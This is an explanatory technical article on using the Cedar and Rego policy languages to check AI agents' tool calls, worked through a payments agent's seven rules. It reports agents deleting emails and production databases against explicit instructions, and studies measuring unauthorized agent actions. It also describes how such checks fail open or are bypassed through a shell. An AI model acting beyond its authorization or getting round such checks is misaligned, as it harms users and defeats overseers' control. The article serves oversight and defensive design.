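# Portable Policy Languages for Constraining AI Agents Across Runtimes

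## Agents, tool calls and the rules overseers want to impose

A policy language is a formal language for writing rules about what a computer system may do. The rules are precise enough for a program to check a request against them, say to open a file or start a server, without a person's judgement. Open Policy Agent, an open-source program of this kind, checks requests in cloud platforms, software-release pipelines and the gateways in front of web services. Companies have begun to use the same tools on AI agents, which send email, change records and move money. Two of the languages in use are Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, and Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent.

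A company would like to keep its rules when it changes software or vendor, and an auditor would like a single text to read. A policy is portable if it still means the same thing after such a change, and that depends a good deal on what the rest of the agent does.

### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model itself produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist, the model picks one and outputs a structured request, and other software runs the operation.

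The agent runtime is software that sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the model can request, each with a description of its arguments. To use a tool, the model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The runtime runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Many developers build their runtime with an agent framework, a library such as LangChain or CrewAI.

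Take a payments agent in a company's accounts department. It can read records, send email and transfer money, and the records system behind it also offers a delete function. When the model wants to pay a supplier, the runtime sends out something like this (minus some bookkeeping fields):

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "transfer_money",
    "arguments": { "payee": "Marlow Print", "amount_usd": 2400 }
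  }
}
```

The format is the one used by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a single replacement for the custom connection that every new data source had required. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. In *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026), MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky, list agent identity and enterprise security among their next priorities.

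Under MCP, a server offers tools and a client, usually part of the runtime, requests the list. Each tool has a name, a description and an input schema that defines its arguments and their types. A tool may also carry annotations about its behaviour, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. A schema can require an amount to be a number and cap it, but it can't take account of the agent's earlier actions.

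Ordinary software receives a model's tool request before executing the function, so overseers can check the request at that point. But Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished before the customer's application sees them, so a check in the application comes too late.

### Seven rules in a prompt

Suppose the people responsible for the payments agent want to impose seven rules:

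1. The agent never deletes a record.
2. No single transfer exceeds $2,500.
3. Each transfer needs a human's approval of the same payee and amount within the past hour.
4. Transfers in any hour total at most $5,000.
5. After reading a confidential record, the agent sends no email outside the company.
6. No email misleads a customer.
7. The agent reports every failed transfer to a supervisor within a day.

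The easiest place to put these rules is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the runtime puts in front of every conversation. This is useful, but Microsoft points out that a prompt instruction sits in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents, tool results and possibly an attacker's words. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that a security design must treat the model as an untrusted actor. The transfer function doesn't check the prompt, so it will move $9,000 if the model writes a well-formed request for that amount.

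In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting emails anyway. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction to wait was apparently lost when the software compressed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory; the same workflow had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Fortune (2025) reported that a Replit coding agent wiped a live company database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) describes a Cursor agent that deleted a production database despite an instruction against destructive commands. Live Science's *'I violated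 every principle I was given'* quotes the affected company's statement that it was running the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules in the project configuration.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents and ran each with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents did something outside the user's authorization in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning effort barely changed the average (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%). These figures count actions beyond the task the user had assigned, so not every one of these runs broke a written rule.

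In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an open 26-billion-parameter model an airline's policy in its system prompt and had it handle simulated customers. Of the tool calls that changed something, 66.3% broke the policy. When they put a check compiled from the same policy between the model and its tools, the share fell to 2.6%. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of a clause about customer confirmation, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8%.

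A model of that size is small by current standards. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran a similar test on the same airline benchmark with GPT-5.2, since superseded, and their checks still fired in 43 of 250 trials. Task success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, a result they call suggestive because they ran only five trials per task and did not repeat the experiment. With the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and that gain held up in a second set of runs. Of the failures they observed in the weaker model, 78% were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error and the operator saw a clean transcript.

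A check outside the model enforces whatever its author wrote, including mistakes, so, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness". Of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues used, one was right every time it fired and another was right 5% of the time.

### Deciding and enforcing

Developers could write the check into each tool's own code. Reddy and colleagues found that extra checks add little where tools already refuse forbidden changes. AWS acknowledges that such code is more robust than a prompt but objects that it is hard to maintain, because security logic scattered across many tools and services is hard to audit. The alternative is to keep the rules in one place and split the work between two pieces of software.

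The policy engine reads a policy and a request and returns a verdict, such as allow, deny or escalate to a human. The host is the code in or around the agent runtime that consults the engine and enforces its verdict. Security engineers call the engine a policy decision point and the host a policy enforcement point. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard interface through which the two can exchange requests and decisions without depending on each other's internals. Because the engine doesn't act directly on the agent or the bank, a transfer it denies still goes through if the host ignores the denial.

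What the engine has to go on is the policy input, the structured data about one request that the host gives it. Microsoft's version can hold the tool's arguments, earlier tool calls, the state of any approval, sensitivity labels and the results of classifiers. Now follow the payment to Marlow Print. The model proposes it at 15:10. The runtime has reached an interception point, a fixed place in the loop where the host stops to ask for a verdict, and the host assembles this:

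```json
{
  "tool": "transfer_money",
  "arguments": { "payee": "Marlow Print", "amount_usd": 2400 },
  "time": "15:10",
  "approvals": [
    { "by": "clerk-07", "payee": "Marlow Print",
      "amount_usd": 2400, "time": "14:48" }
  ],
  "transferred_past_hour_usd": 3000
}
```

The model supplies the tool name and the arguments. The host supplies the other facts, having fetched the clerk's approval from another system and added up two earlier transfers of $1,500 each. The engine evaluates the policy against these facts. The amount is under $2,500, and the approval matches and is 22 minutes old. But adding $2,400 to the earlier $3,000 makes $5,400, which is over the hourly cap, so the engine denies the call. The host drops the call, so the transfer function never runs, and the model receives a message with the reason instead of a result. The model can then propose something else or wait. If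 the engine had allowed the call, the host would have passed it along unchanged. In either case, the host's request and the engine's decision are recorded in the decision log.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial system in which a gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request and has an engine evaluate it before the tool runs. This protection covers only requests that go through the gateway, so an agent that also has a command shell or a password for a bank's website can bypass it.

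### The information behind each rule

The ban on deletion (rule 1) and the ceiling on a single transfer (rule 2) can each be checked from the current call alone, using the tool's name for the first and the amount for the second. A policy is stateless if its verdict depends only on the current policy input. How easy such a policy is to write still depends on how the tools divide the work. A function called `delete_record` is easy to match. If the agent instead has a general tool for database commands, like the `execute_sql` example in the MCP specification, the deletion is inside a string of SQL and can't be detected from the tool's name. Relatedly, Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, finds MCP tools easier to audit and control than an open shell.

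Enforcing human approval (rule 3) requires a record of who approved which payee and amount, a clock, and some assurance that the model did not write the record itself. A model can put "approved: true" into a tool call as easily as any other argument. AWS separates trusted data from model-supplied data in a discount example, where the customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter and the order quantity comes from the model. The check by Yu and colleagues likewise collects facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's claims.

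Whether a transfer is allowed under the hourly cap (rule 4) depends on session history, the recorded sequence of an agent's earlier requests and their results. A policy that depends on this history is temporal. MCP has no sessions and keeps no such history. A server can relate one call to the next only if the model passes along an identifier, so the host has to keep the running total. The host's check can still fail when one reply contains several calls, which OpenAI advises developers to assume may happen. If the agent has already moved $2,000 this hour and proposes two more transfers of $2,000 in one reply, a host that checks both before running either will approve both, for a total of $6,000.

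A host can also calculate the total itself and pass it to the engine, as in the Marlow Print example. The policy then only compares two numbers, and part of the rule is in the host's code, where a reader of the policy will not find it.

The restriction on outside email (rule 5) depends on both history and labels. Someone must have marked the record as confidential, the host must track whether the agent has read it, and the policy input must show whether the recipient is outside the company. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the chat service Slack, which is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Traditional access control can determine whether the credential may reach Slack, but it cannot express a condition on what the agent has read in the meantime.

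For misleading email (rule 6), the tool call's arguments include the text but no field that shows whether it is misleading. Deciding that requires knowing the facts and judging what the customer would believe after reading it. The host can run a classifier or a second model on the draft and add the result to the policy input. In that case the classifier or model makes the judgement, and the engine only compares its score with a threshold.

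Rule 7, the duty to report failed transfers, requires an action, while the other six rules forbid one. Policy engines evaluate the actions an agent proposes, so they can't detect a report that the agent forgets to propose. Someone has to supply the outcome of each transfer, a record of the reports sent, and a program that checks when the day has run out. MCP returns some failures, such as server faults, as protocol errors and others as ordinary results with an error flag, so the host must check for both.

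### Three senses of portability

A policy can be called portable in three senses, and it can be portable in one sense but not the others.

People who call a policy portable may mean that the same text works in another engine. For example, a company might move the Cedar file containing its $2,500 ceiling to a different Cedar engine or to a newer version of the same one. The policy is portable in this sense if every request gets the same verdict as before.

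They may mean that a rule keeps its meaning when translated into another policy language. If the company switches from Cedar to Rego, somebody has to rewrite the ceiling so that it decides every request as the original did. The Authorization API lets a host keep sending requests in the same format when the engine behind it changes. But the standard, which the OpenID Foundation publishes, doesn't cover the policy language, so the rules themselves still have to be translated.

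Portability may also mean that a policy has the same effect in another agent runtime, with the same text and engine but a new host. Microsoft wants this kind of portability. It complains that companies must rewrite the same policy for the built-in hooks of every framework they use. In its demonstration of the Agent Control Specification, one Rego rule against external email produces the same denial in a Python program and a Node program. Both programs load the same compiled core, so the demonstration is little evidence that policy text can move between independent engines.

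Overseers care most that a policy has the same effect in every runtime, because they want the transfer stopped, and a correct verdict stops nothing if the host mishandles it. That effect can easily change even when the policy does not. Under the Model Context Protocol, tool names should be unique within a server but may repeat across servers, so the protocol suggests that clients using several servers add a prefix. If the payments agent moves to such a client, `delete_record` may become `records.delete_record`, which a rule matching the old name does not cover. If a runtime passes amounts in cents, the $2,500 ceiling becomes $25. If the check itself crashes, the software that Reddy and colleagues built lets the call proceed, while Microsoft's specification calls for failing closed, that is, refusing the call.

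## How Cedar decides a request and what it leaves out

AWS released Cedar in May 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), presents the language as a way to take permissions out of application code. AWS has since handed Cedar to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a neutral host for open-source projects. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among the adopters.

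Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), who all worked on Cedar at AWS, give the fullest account of its design in *Cedar*. They wanted a language that could express common access rules, run fast, protect policy authors from their own mistakes and let other programs analyze policies. Expressiveness conflicts with the other aims, and the designers resolved this largely by leaving features out.

### The request and the schema

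Every question put to Cedar has four parts: who wants to act (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the resource) and the circumstances (the context). A tool call fits this form easily. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the arrangement for AgentCore, where the tool's arguments arrive in the context. In a simplified version of that arrangement, the payment to Marlow Print looks like this:

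```
principal: Agent::"payments"
action:    Action::"transfer_money"
resource:  Gateway::"accounts"
context:   { "payee": "Marlow Print", "amount_usd": 2400 }
```

Names like `Agent::"payments"` refer to entities, pieces of application data that the host makes available with the request. An entity can have attributes, such as an owner, and can belong to other entities, as a user belongs to a team. Teams can belong to larger teams, but no team can contain itself, directly or through other teams. A rule for `principal in Team::"finance"` covers the team's direct members and the members of any team inside it.

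A schema declares which entities and actions exist and what each request must contain:

```
entity Agent;
entity Gateway;
action read_record, send_email, delete_record
  appliesTo { principal: [Agent], resource: [Gateway] };
action transfer_money appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent], resource: [Gateway],
  context: { payee: String, amount_usd: Long }
};
```

`Long` is a whole number, so amounts with cents would need Cedar's decimal type. When somebody writes or changes a policy, a separate program, the validator, checks it against the schema and rejects a misspelt field or a comparison between a number and text. According to Cedar's language guide, the engine doesn't use the schema when it decides a request. A policy that passed can also become invalid when the schema changes, according to Cedar's page on validation, and an agent's tools may change often.

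### Two rules and two requests

Here are the ban on deletion and the $2,500 ceiling, with a general permission in front of them:

```
// A: the payments agent may use any tool
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payments",
  action,
  resource
);

// B: rule 1, no deletion
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete_record",
  resource
);

// C: rule 2, no transfer above $2,500
forbid (
  principal,
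  action == Action::"transfer_money",
  resource
) when { context.amount_usd > 2500 };
```

Each statement starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The part in round brackets is the scope, which limits the principals, actions and resources the statement covers. A `when` or `unless` clause can add conditions. Cedar evaluates each statement to true or false for the request. It allows the request if at least one `permit` is true and no `forbid` is true, and denies it otherwise.

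Take the $2,400 transfer. A is true, because the principal is the payments agent. B is false, because the action is not `delete_record`. C covers transfers, but 2,400 is not greater than 2,500, so C is false too. One permit is true and no forbid is, so Cedar allows the transfer. (The engine denied this same payment earlier because of the hourly cap, which this policy doesn't contain.)

Now suppose the agent asks to delete a record. A is true again, since it covers every action, and B is also true. A single true forbid overrides any number of permits, so Cedar denies the request. It also returns the identity of the statement responsible, B, which the host can write to the decision log.

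Statement A is necessary because Cedar denies by default. Without it, this policy would deny every request, including harmless ones to read a record.

The order of the statements makes no difference. AWS sums up the scheme as "Default deny, forbid wins, no ordering". This is useful to an overseer because adding a forbid can only shrink the set of allowed requests, and no permit that a developer adds later can override it. A compliance team could keep B and C in its own file and leave the permits to the people who build the agent.

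### When a statement errors

That guarantee can fail when a statement produces an error. Suppose an update to the transfer tool renames `amount_usd` to `amount`, and the agent asks to move $9,000. Statement C looks for `context.amount_usd`, which no longer exists. Cedar deliberately has no null value to stand in for missing data, so C produces an error and Cedar ignores it. Cedar's security guide calls this behaviour "skip-on-error", and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) also describes it. With only A left, Cedar allows the transfer.

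Skipping statements that cause errors prevents one broken statement from blocking every request it is checked against, including requests unrelated to its purpose. But for a payment limit, most overseers would surely prefer that an error block the request.

They can get it in several ways. The host can check that each request fits the schema before asking for a verdict. Cutler and colleagues proved that a validated policy never hits a missing field or a mismatched type as long as the request and the entity data conform to the schema. The engine also reports which statements failed, so the host can refuse whenever that list isn't empty. Or the author can write the ceiling so that missing data counts against the agent:

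```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"transfer_money",
  resource
) unless {
  context has amount_usd && context.amount_usd <= 2500
};
```

If the field is missing, the `has` test is false and Cedar never reads the amount. The exception doesn't apply, so Cedar applies the forbid and denies the transfer. An amount sent as text would still cause an error, so the host's check is still needed.

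Another option is to drop the general permission and permit transfers only `when { context.amount_usd <= 2500 }`. If evaluating that condition causes an error, Cedar ignores the permit and denies the request. But any other permit that covers transfers would allow amounts above the limit, a problem that forbid statements avoid.

### What Cedar omits

Cedar has no general loops. A policy can't change data, call an outside service or read a clock, and it keeps no state between requests. Cedar offers a simple wildcard match for text. It can compare, add and subtract numbers and, in the 2024 design, multiply them by a constant. It can test whether a set contains a value but can't run an arbitrary search through it.

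In return, evaluation always ends, and the same request with the same policy and entity data always gets the same verdict. Running time usually grows in proportion to the size of the policy, though some set operations can make it grow with the square of that size. The engine can also skip statements whose scope names a different principal or resource. Cutler and colleagues modeled Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that skipping these statements never changes a verdict. They also proved that Cedar denies requests by default and that forbids override permits, and they test the working engine against the model.

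Their speed tests compared Cedar 3.0.1 with Rego 0.61.0 on an Amazon EC2 m5.4xlarge server, using sample applications for sharing documents, hosting code and keeping to-do lists. Each data point covered 100,000 random requests with all data already in memory. Rego's median time, averaged over the input sizes, was 42.8 to 80.8 times Cedar's. In the document test with 50 users, groups, documents and folders, Cedar took 5 microseconds and Rego took 676.

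Cedar's own developers chose these tests, and all three applications rely on nested membership, which is built into Cedar but has to be programmed in Rego. According to the paper, Rego scales much better if the application works out the memberships beforehand. The difference matters little for most agents, because 676 microseconds is less than a thousandth of a second and a language model commonly needs seconds to produce the tool call.

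### Comparing two policies

The omissions matter more for analysis. When someone edits a policy, the overseer wants to know whether the new version allows anything the old one did not. Tests can check only a sample of the possible requests, but Cedar's symbolic compiler translates both versions into logical formulas that cover every request the schema permits. It passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Here, those values would describe a request that only the new version allows, and if there is no such request, the solver proves that there is none.

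*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating Cedar with language models, treats a policy as the set of requests it permits. The overseer then asks whether the new policy permits any request that the old one did not.

Suppose a colleague changes the condition in statement C from

`context.amount_usd > 2500`

to

`context.amount_usd > 2500 && context.payee != "Marlow Print"`.

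Write *x* for the amount and *p* for the payee, and consider only transfers by the payments agent. The two policies allow:

- old: *x* ≤ 2500
- new: *x* ≤ 2500 or *p* = "Marlow Print"

A request that the new policy allows and the old one denies must satisfy the second line and fail the first:

(*x* ≤ 2500 or *p* = "Marlow Print") and *x* > 2500

Since *x* can't be both at most 2,500 and above it, this reduces to *p* = "Marlow Print" and *x* > 2500. The solver returns a concrete counterexample, such as a transfer of $2,501 to Marlow Print. The formula for the reverse question, whether the old policy allows anything the new one denies, has no solution. The new policy is therefore strictly more permissive, and it has no upper limit for Marlow Print. A test suite that used only other payees would have passed it.

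If the colleague had written `context.amount_usd >= 2501` instead, the solver would have proved the two versions equivalent, because no whole number lies between 2,500 and 2,501.

The command-line tool that AWS released with *Introducing Cedar Analysis* compares two versions of a policy and, for each kind of request, reports the new one as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each version allows something the other denies). In AWS's example, the developer of a photo-sharing application splits one statement into three to make it easier to read. One of the three forbids access to private files, so owners can no longer see their own private photos, and the tool reports the new version as less permissive.

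An overseer can rely on these answers because the translation is sound, meaning that if the analysis finds no difference there is none, and complete, meaning that every difference it reports is real. The resulting formulas are also decidable, so a procedure exists that always ends in a yes or a no. Cutler and colleagues know of no earlier authorization language with all three properties.

Nested membership was the difficult part. A solver might generate a case in which team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A, and report a difference that could never occur. A general rule that no team belongs to itself would prevent this, but formulas about all teams make the problem undecidable. Any one policy refers to only a limited number of entities, so the compiler applies the rule only to those. The proof that this works was on paper in 2024, and AWS has since completed it in Lean.

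Translating and solving took a median of about 45 to 134 milliseconds per comparison on the three sample applications, which is fast enough to run on every edit.

Each of the solver's answers holds only for a particular schema. In one experiment, Cutler and colleagues replaced a statement covering a list of actions with a separate statement for each action, and the solver found the two versions equivalent. They then added to the schema a new action that belonged to one of the listed actions. The original policy covered the new action but the rewritten one did not, so the same edit was now a mistake. Since the solver only compares one policy text with another, it also doesn't detect a wrong limit that appears in both.

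### Why Amazon and NVIDIA chose it

AWS says it uses Cedar in AgentCore Policy because Cedar is fast, readable and supports analysis. The service uses this analysis to check policies against a schema, which it generates from the descriptions of the agent's MCP tools. The validator can then catch a policy that refers to a tool or argument that doesn't exist. When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, the service also looks for statements that conflict or do nothing, and refuses the change if it finds an error.

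AgentCore also evaluates the policy before the agent proposes any action. When the agent requests its list of tools, the gateway omits those the policy would deny regardless of the arguments. Under statement B, the payments agent would never see `delete_record` but would still see `transfer_money`, because some transfers are allowed.

The claim about readability is the weakest of the three. AWS writes that auditors without a technical background can understand its sample policy for bulk discounts, and they probably can. Reading a Cedar policy is a reasonable way to learn what it is about, but a poor way to check what a change to it does. In the same article, AWS shows an edit that adds a condition to an exception in a discount policy. AWS notes that the change looks more restrictive at first glance, but it lets through an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version would have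 blocked.

AWS created Cedar, so its own use of Cedar is not strong evidence that the language suits agents better than the alternatives. NVIDIA's decision is more informative. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, confines each agent to a sandbox. CNCF (2026) accepted it as a project on 10 November. OpenShell's policies have been written in YAML, a plain-text format for configuration files. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* divides the fields into static ones, which are fixed when the sandbox starts, and dynamic ones, which an operator can change while it runs.

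NVIDIA had wanted to reason about these policies for some time. In September, Watson (2026) explained in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* how to encode a complete OpenShell policy as logic for Z3, another SMT solver, to analyze changes in a long-running agent's permissions. Cedar already includes a translation of this kind that has been proved correct.

In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, posted on 9 November, Raman (2026) gives three reasons for the switch: comparisons between policies are decidable, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies. The post includes a network policy in YAML and the same policy in Cedar. However, Raman lists a prover and temporal policies as future work, so two of the three reasons concern features that OpenShell users did not yet have. Calling Cedar a "standard" is also a little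 generous, since it is still at CNCF's Sandbox stage, which is for early projects.

### The rules that stay outside

Cedar can fully express only two of the seven rules for the payments agent, the ban on deletion and the ceiling on a single transfer. Rules 3, 4 and 5 (approval, the hourly cap and email after a confidential record) need facts about earlier events. Cedar doesn't keep those facts, so the host has to prepare them.

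How much preparation this takes depends on the rule. For the hourly cap, the host's running total is enough, once the schema declares it:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"transfer_money",
  resource
) unless {
  context.transferred_past_hour_usd + context.amount_usd <= 5000
};
```

This statement denies the payment to Marlow Print. But if the host forgets to send the total, the statement errors and Cedar skips it.

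Checking approval takes more work. If the host passes a single approval and the current time, Cedar can check the payee, the amount and the one-hour limit. A Cedar refund policy from AWS does similar arithmetic with a 90-day limit. If the host passes a list of approvals, Cedar can't search it for one that matches and is recent enough. It can only check whether the list contains an exact value, so the host must first discard the old approvals and reduce the rest to payee and amount. Cedar also returns only allow or deny, so a host that wants to send unapproved transfers to a human must work out which denials call for that.

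To identify outside email, Cedar can check a single recipient with a pattern such as `like "*@example.com"`, but it can't apply the pattern to each address in a list. The host would have to check the list and also track what the agent has read.

Cedar can't detect misleading email (rule 6) because it can only match phrases in the draft and can't call a classifier itself. A Cedar policy also can't express the duty to report failed transfers (rule 7), since it can only allow or deny a request that the host sends.

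## How Rego decides a request and what its flexibility costs

Rego can do much of what Cedar's designers ruled out. A Rego policy can search a list, add up numbers, read the clock and call an outside service. Its engine, Open Policy Agent (OPA), is also more established. It is at CNCF's most mature stage, "graduated", while Cedar is at the earliest.

Open Policy Agent presents OPA as a general-purpose engine. It accepts and can return any JSON, the text format of the payments agent's tool calls. Unlike Cedar, it has no fixed fields for a principal, an action and a resource, so each team decides how to structure a request.

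### Rules as queries

A Rego policy reads two documents. One, `input`, is the policy input that the host sends with each request. The other, `data`, holds longer-lived facts such as a list of suppliers, which OPA normally keeps in memory, according to CNCF's *OPA security self-assessment*. This rule picks out small payments to known suppliers:

```
routine_payment if {
  some supplier in data.suppliers
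  supplier.name == input.arguments.payee
  input.arguments.amount_usd <= 500
}
```

OPA looks for a supplier that makes every line true, and one match is enough. A second `routine_payment` rule would add another way for it to be true. Rego takes this style from Datalog, a language for querying databases of facts. The author states the conditions, and the engine does the search.

It's easy to write "some" where the rule needs "all". Suppose a team wants to recognize email that stays inside the company:

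```
all_internal if {
  some address in input.arguments.to
  endswith(address, "@example.com")
}
```

An email to one colleague and one journalist passes because the rule requires only one internal address. The rule should use the keyword `every` instead. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, the main guide to Rego, calls a similar error a common mistake. With Cedar, the host has to check that every address is internal.

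### Undefined and false

If no values make a rule's body true, the rule is undefined, meaning it has no value. A reference to a missing field is also undefined, and so is any comparison that uses it, including `!=`.

Take a policy with a single rule:

```
allow := input.arguments.amount_usd <= 2500
```

Suppose the host blocks a transfer when `allow` is false. If an update to the tool renames `amount_usd` to `amount`, the comparison has nothing to compare and `allow` is undefined. The host doesn't find the value false, so it lets the transfer through. One more line repairs this:

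```
default allow := false
```

OPA uses the default only when the rule would otherwise be undefined:

| Request | Without the default | With the default |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 in `amount_usd` | true | true |
| $9,000 in `amount_usd` | false | false |
| $9,000 in `amount` | undefined | false |

A host that runs a tool only on an explicit `true` would have been safe either way, but the person who writes the policy often doesn't write the host.

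### The ban on deletion and the transfer ceiling

The following policy gives the same verdicts as the three Cedar statements, provided the host puts the agent's name in the input:

```
package payments

default allow := false

# A: the payments agent may use any tool
#    unless a rule below denies the call
allow if {
  input.agent == "payments"
  count(deny) == 0
}

# B: rule 1, no deletion
deny contains "agents may not delete records" if {
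  input.tool == "delete_record"
}

# C: rule 2, no transfer above $2,500
deny contains "transfer above $2,500" if {
  input.tool == "transfer_money"
  input.arguments.amount_usd > 2500
}
```

Here `deny` is a set of messages, and each `deny` rule adds one if its body is true. For the $2,400 payment to Marlow Print, neither rule adds a message, so the count is zero and `allow` is true. For a request to delete a record, B adds its message, so the body of A fails and `allow` falls back to false. The host can pass the message to the model as the reason for the denial.

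In Cedar, a forbid always beats a permit. Rego has no such principle, and `deny` is just a name. It blocks a call only because the author of A wrote `count(deny) == 0`. If a colleague later adds

```
allow if input.arguments.payee == "Marlow Print"
```

then a $9,000 transfer to Marlow Print gets `allow` = true, even though the `deny` set contains an objection. A careful host would therefore also ask for `deny`, and refuse the call if it contains anything.

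When the renamed field `amount` holds $9,000, the comparison in C is undefined, so C adds no message and OPA allows the transfer, as Cedar did. The default doesn't help this time, because A is true. Open Policy Agent documents the same problem in a policy that should reject software images from untrusted sources. A misspelled field name in the policy causes OPA to return an empty list for a request with two forbidden images, as it would for a harmless request.

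To close the gap, the author can define what a good amount looks like and deny everything else:

```
amount_ok if {
  is_number(input.arguments.amount_usd)
  input.arguments.amount_usd <= 2500
}

deny contains "no valid amount up to $2,500" if {
  input.tool == "transfer_money"
  not amount_ok
}
```

If the field is missing, `amount_ok` is undefined, so `not amount_ok` is true. This pattern is the Rego counterpart of Cedar's `forbid ... unless`, and it also catches an amount sent as text.

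The way a rule builds its error message can stop it from denying a request. Suppose C used the function `sprintf` to include the payee's name in its message. If a request lacked a payee, `sprintf` would have an undefined argument, the whole rule would produce nothing, and a $9,000 transfer would pass. OPA's developers now recommend a newer way of building text, which inserts the word `<undefined>` for a missing value and lets the rule continue.

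Built-in functions that fail at runtime also return undefined by default. OPA has a strict setting that stops the evaluation with an error instead, but the software calling OPA has to turn it on, so the policy text alone doesn't show which behavior applies.

### The hourly cap

For the $5,000 hourly cap (rule 4), Cedar needed the host to supply a finished total. Rego can work from the list of transfers:

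```json
{
  "agent": "payments",
  "tool": "transfer_money",
  "arguments": { "payee": "Marlow Print", "amount_usd": 2400 },
  "now": "2026-12-04T15:10:00Z",
  "transfers": [
    { "amount_usd": 900,  "time": "2026-12-04T13:05:00Z" },
    { "amount_usd": 1500, "time": "2026-12-04T14:20:00Z" },
    { "amount_usd": 1500, "time": "2026-12-04T14:35:00Z" }
  ]
}
```

The policy selects the transfers from the past hour and adds them up:

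```
hour_ago := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.now) -
  time.parse_duration_ns("1h")

recent := [t.amount_usd |
  some t in input.transfers
  time.parse_rfc3339_ns(t.time) > hour_ago
]

deny contains "more than $5,000 in an hour" if {
  input.tool == "transfer_money"
  sum(recent) + input.arguments.amount_usd > 5000
}
```

The transfer at 13:05 is too old, so `recent` is [1500, 1500]. Adding the new $2,400 brings the total to $5,400, and OPA adds the message to `deny`. The length of the window and what counts towards the total are now written in the policy, whereas in the Cedar version they were in the host's code.

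The square brackets around the definition of `recent` build an array, which keeps duplicates. Curly brackets would build a set, which drops them, so the two equal transfers would count as one. The total would be $3,900 and the payment would go through. A test with two different amounts would not reveal the mistake.

Missing history is just as easy to overlook. If the host leaves out `transfers`, the array is empty and its sum is zero, as though the agent had never paid anyone. If one entry has a malformed time, the parsing function returns undefined and that transfer is left out of the total. Another `deny` rule containing `not input.transfers` would catch a missing list, but not a malformed entry or an incomplete list.

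OPA doesn't add the approved transfer to the list, because a policy can read `input` and `data` but can't change either. The host still has to record each transfer and include it with the next request.

### Clocks and network calls

The policy above takes the time from the host. It could instead call OPA's own clock, `time.now_ns`, but then the same input could get a different verdict a minute later. Open Policy Agent's *time-now-ns-twice*, a documentation page for Rego's linter (a program that looks for likely mistakes), lists the clock and the network function `http.send` as exceptions to the general rule that repeated queries get the same decision. Open Policy Agent also notes that the clock returns the same time throughout one evaluation, so a single verdict can't depend on two different times.

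With `http.send`, the policy could also fetch the list of transfers from the bank's ledger, so the host could no longer omit one. But according to Open Policy Agent's *HTTP*, a request times out after five seconds by default, and a failed call returns undefined. The policy above would then treat an unreachable ledger as an hour without transfers. To prevent this, the policy's author can set an option that returns the error as data, and deny the transfer if there is an error. The author can also have OPA reuse earlier responses to save time, but a ledger response from ten minutes ago doesn't include a transfer the agent made five minutes ago.

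`http.send` is not a reliable way for the policy itself to report a failed transfer to the supervisor under rule 7. OPA may answer a repeated request from its cache, so the report might never be sent. The documentation also forbids using the function to change anything in an outside system.

Network access also lets a malicious Rego policy leak data, which a Cedar policy can't do. CNCF's *Open Policy Agent best practices for a secure deployment* (2025) describes how an attacker who can supply a policy could use network functions to send out passwords and other secrets.

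### Verdicts in any shape

Cedar returns only allow or deny, whereas a Rego policy can return "escalate" along with the name of the person to ask. But each team has to invent its own format for decisions. OPA's introductory examples variously use a yes-or-no `allow`, a set of messages and a set of server names. The guardrail policy in Cisco AI Defense's *Writing Rego* defines fields including an action, a severity and a reason. A host written for one of these formats can't use another without an adapter.

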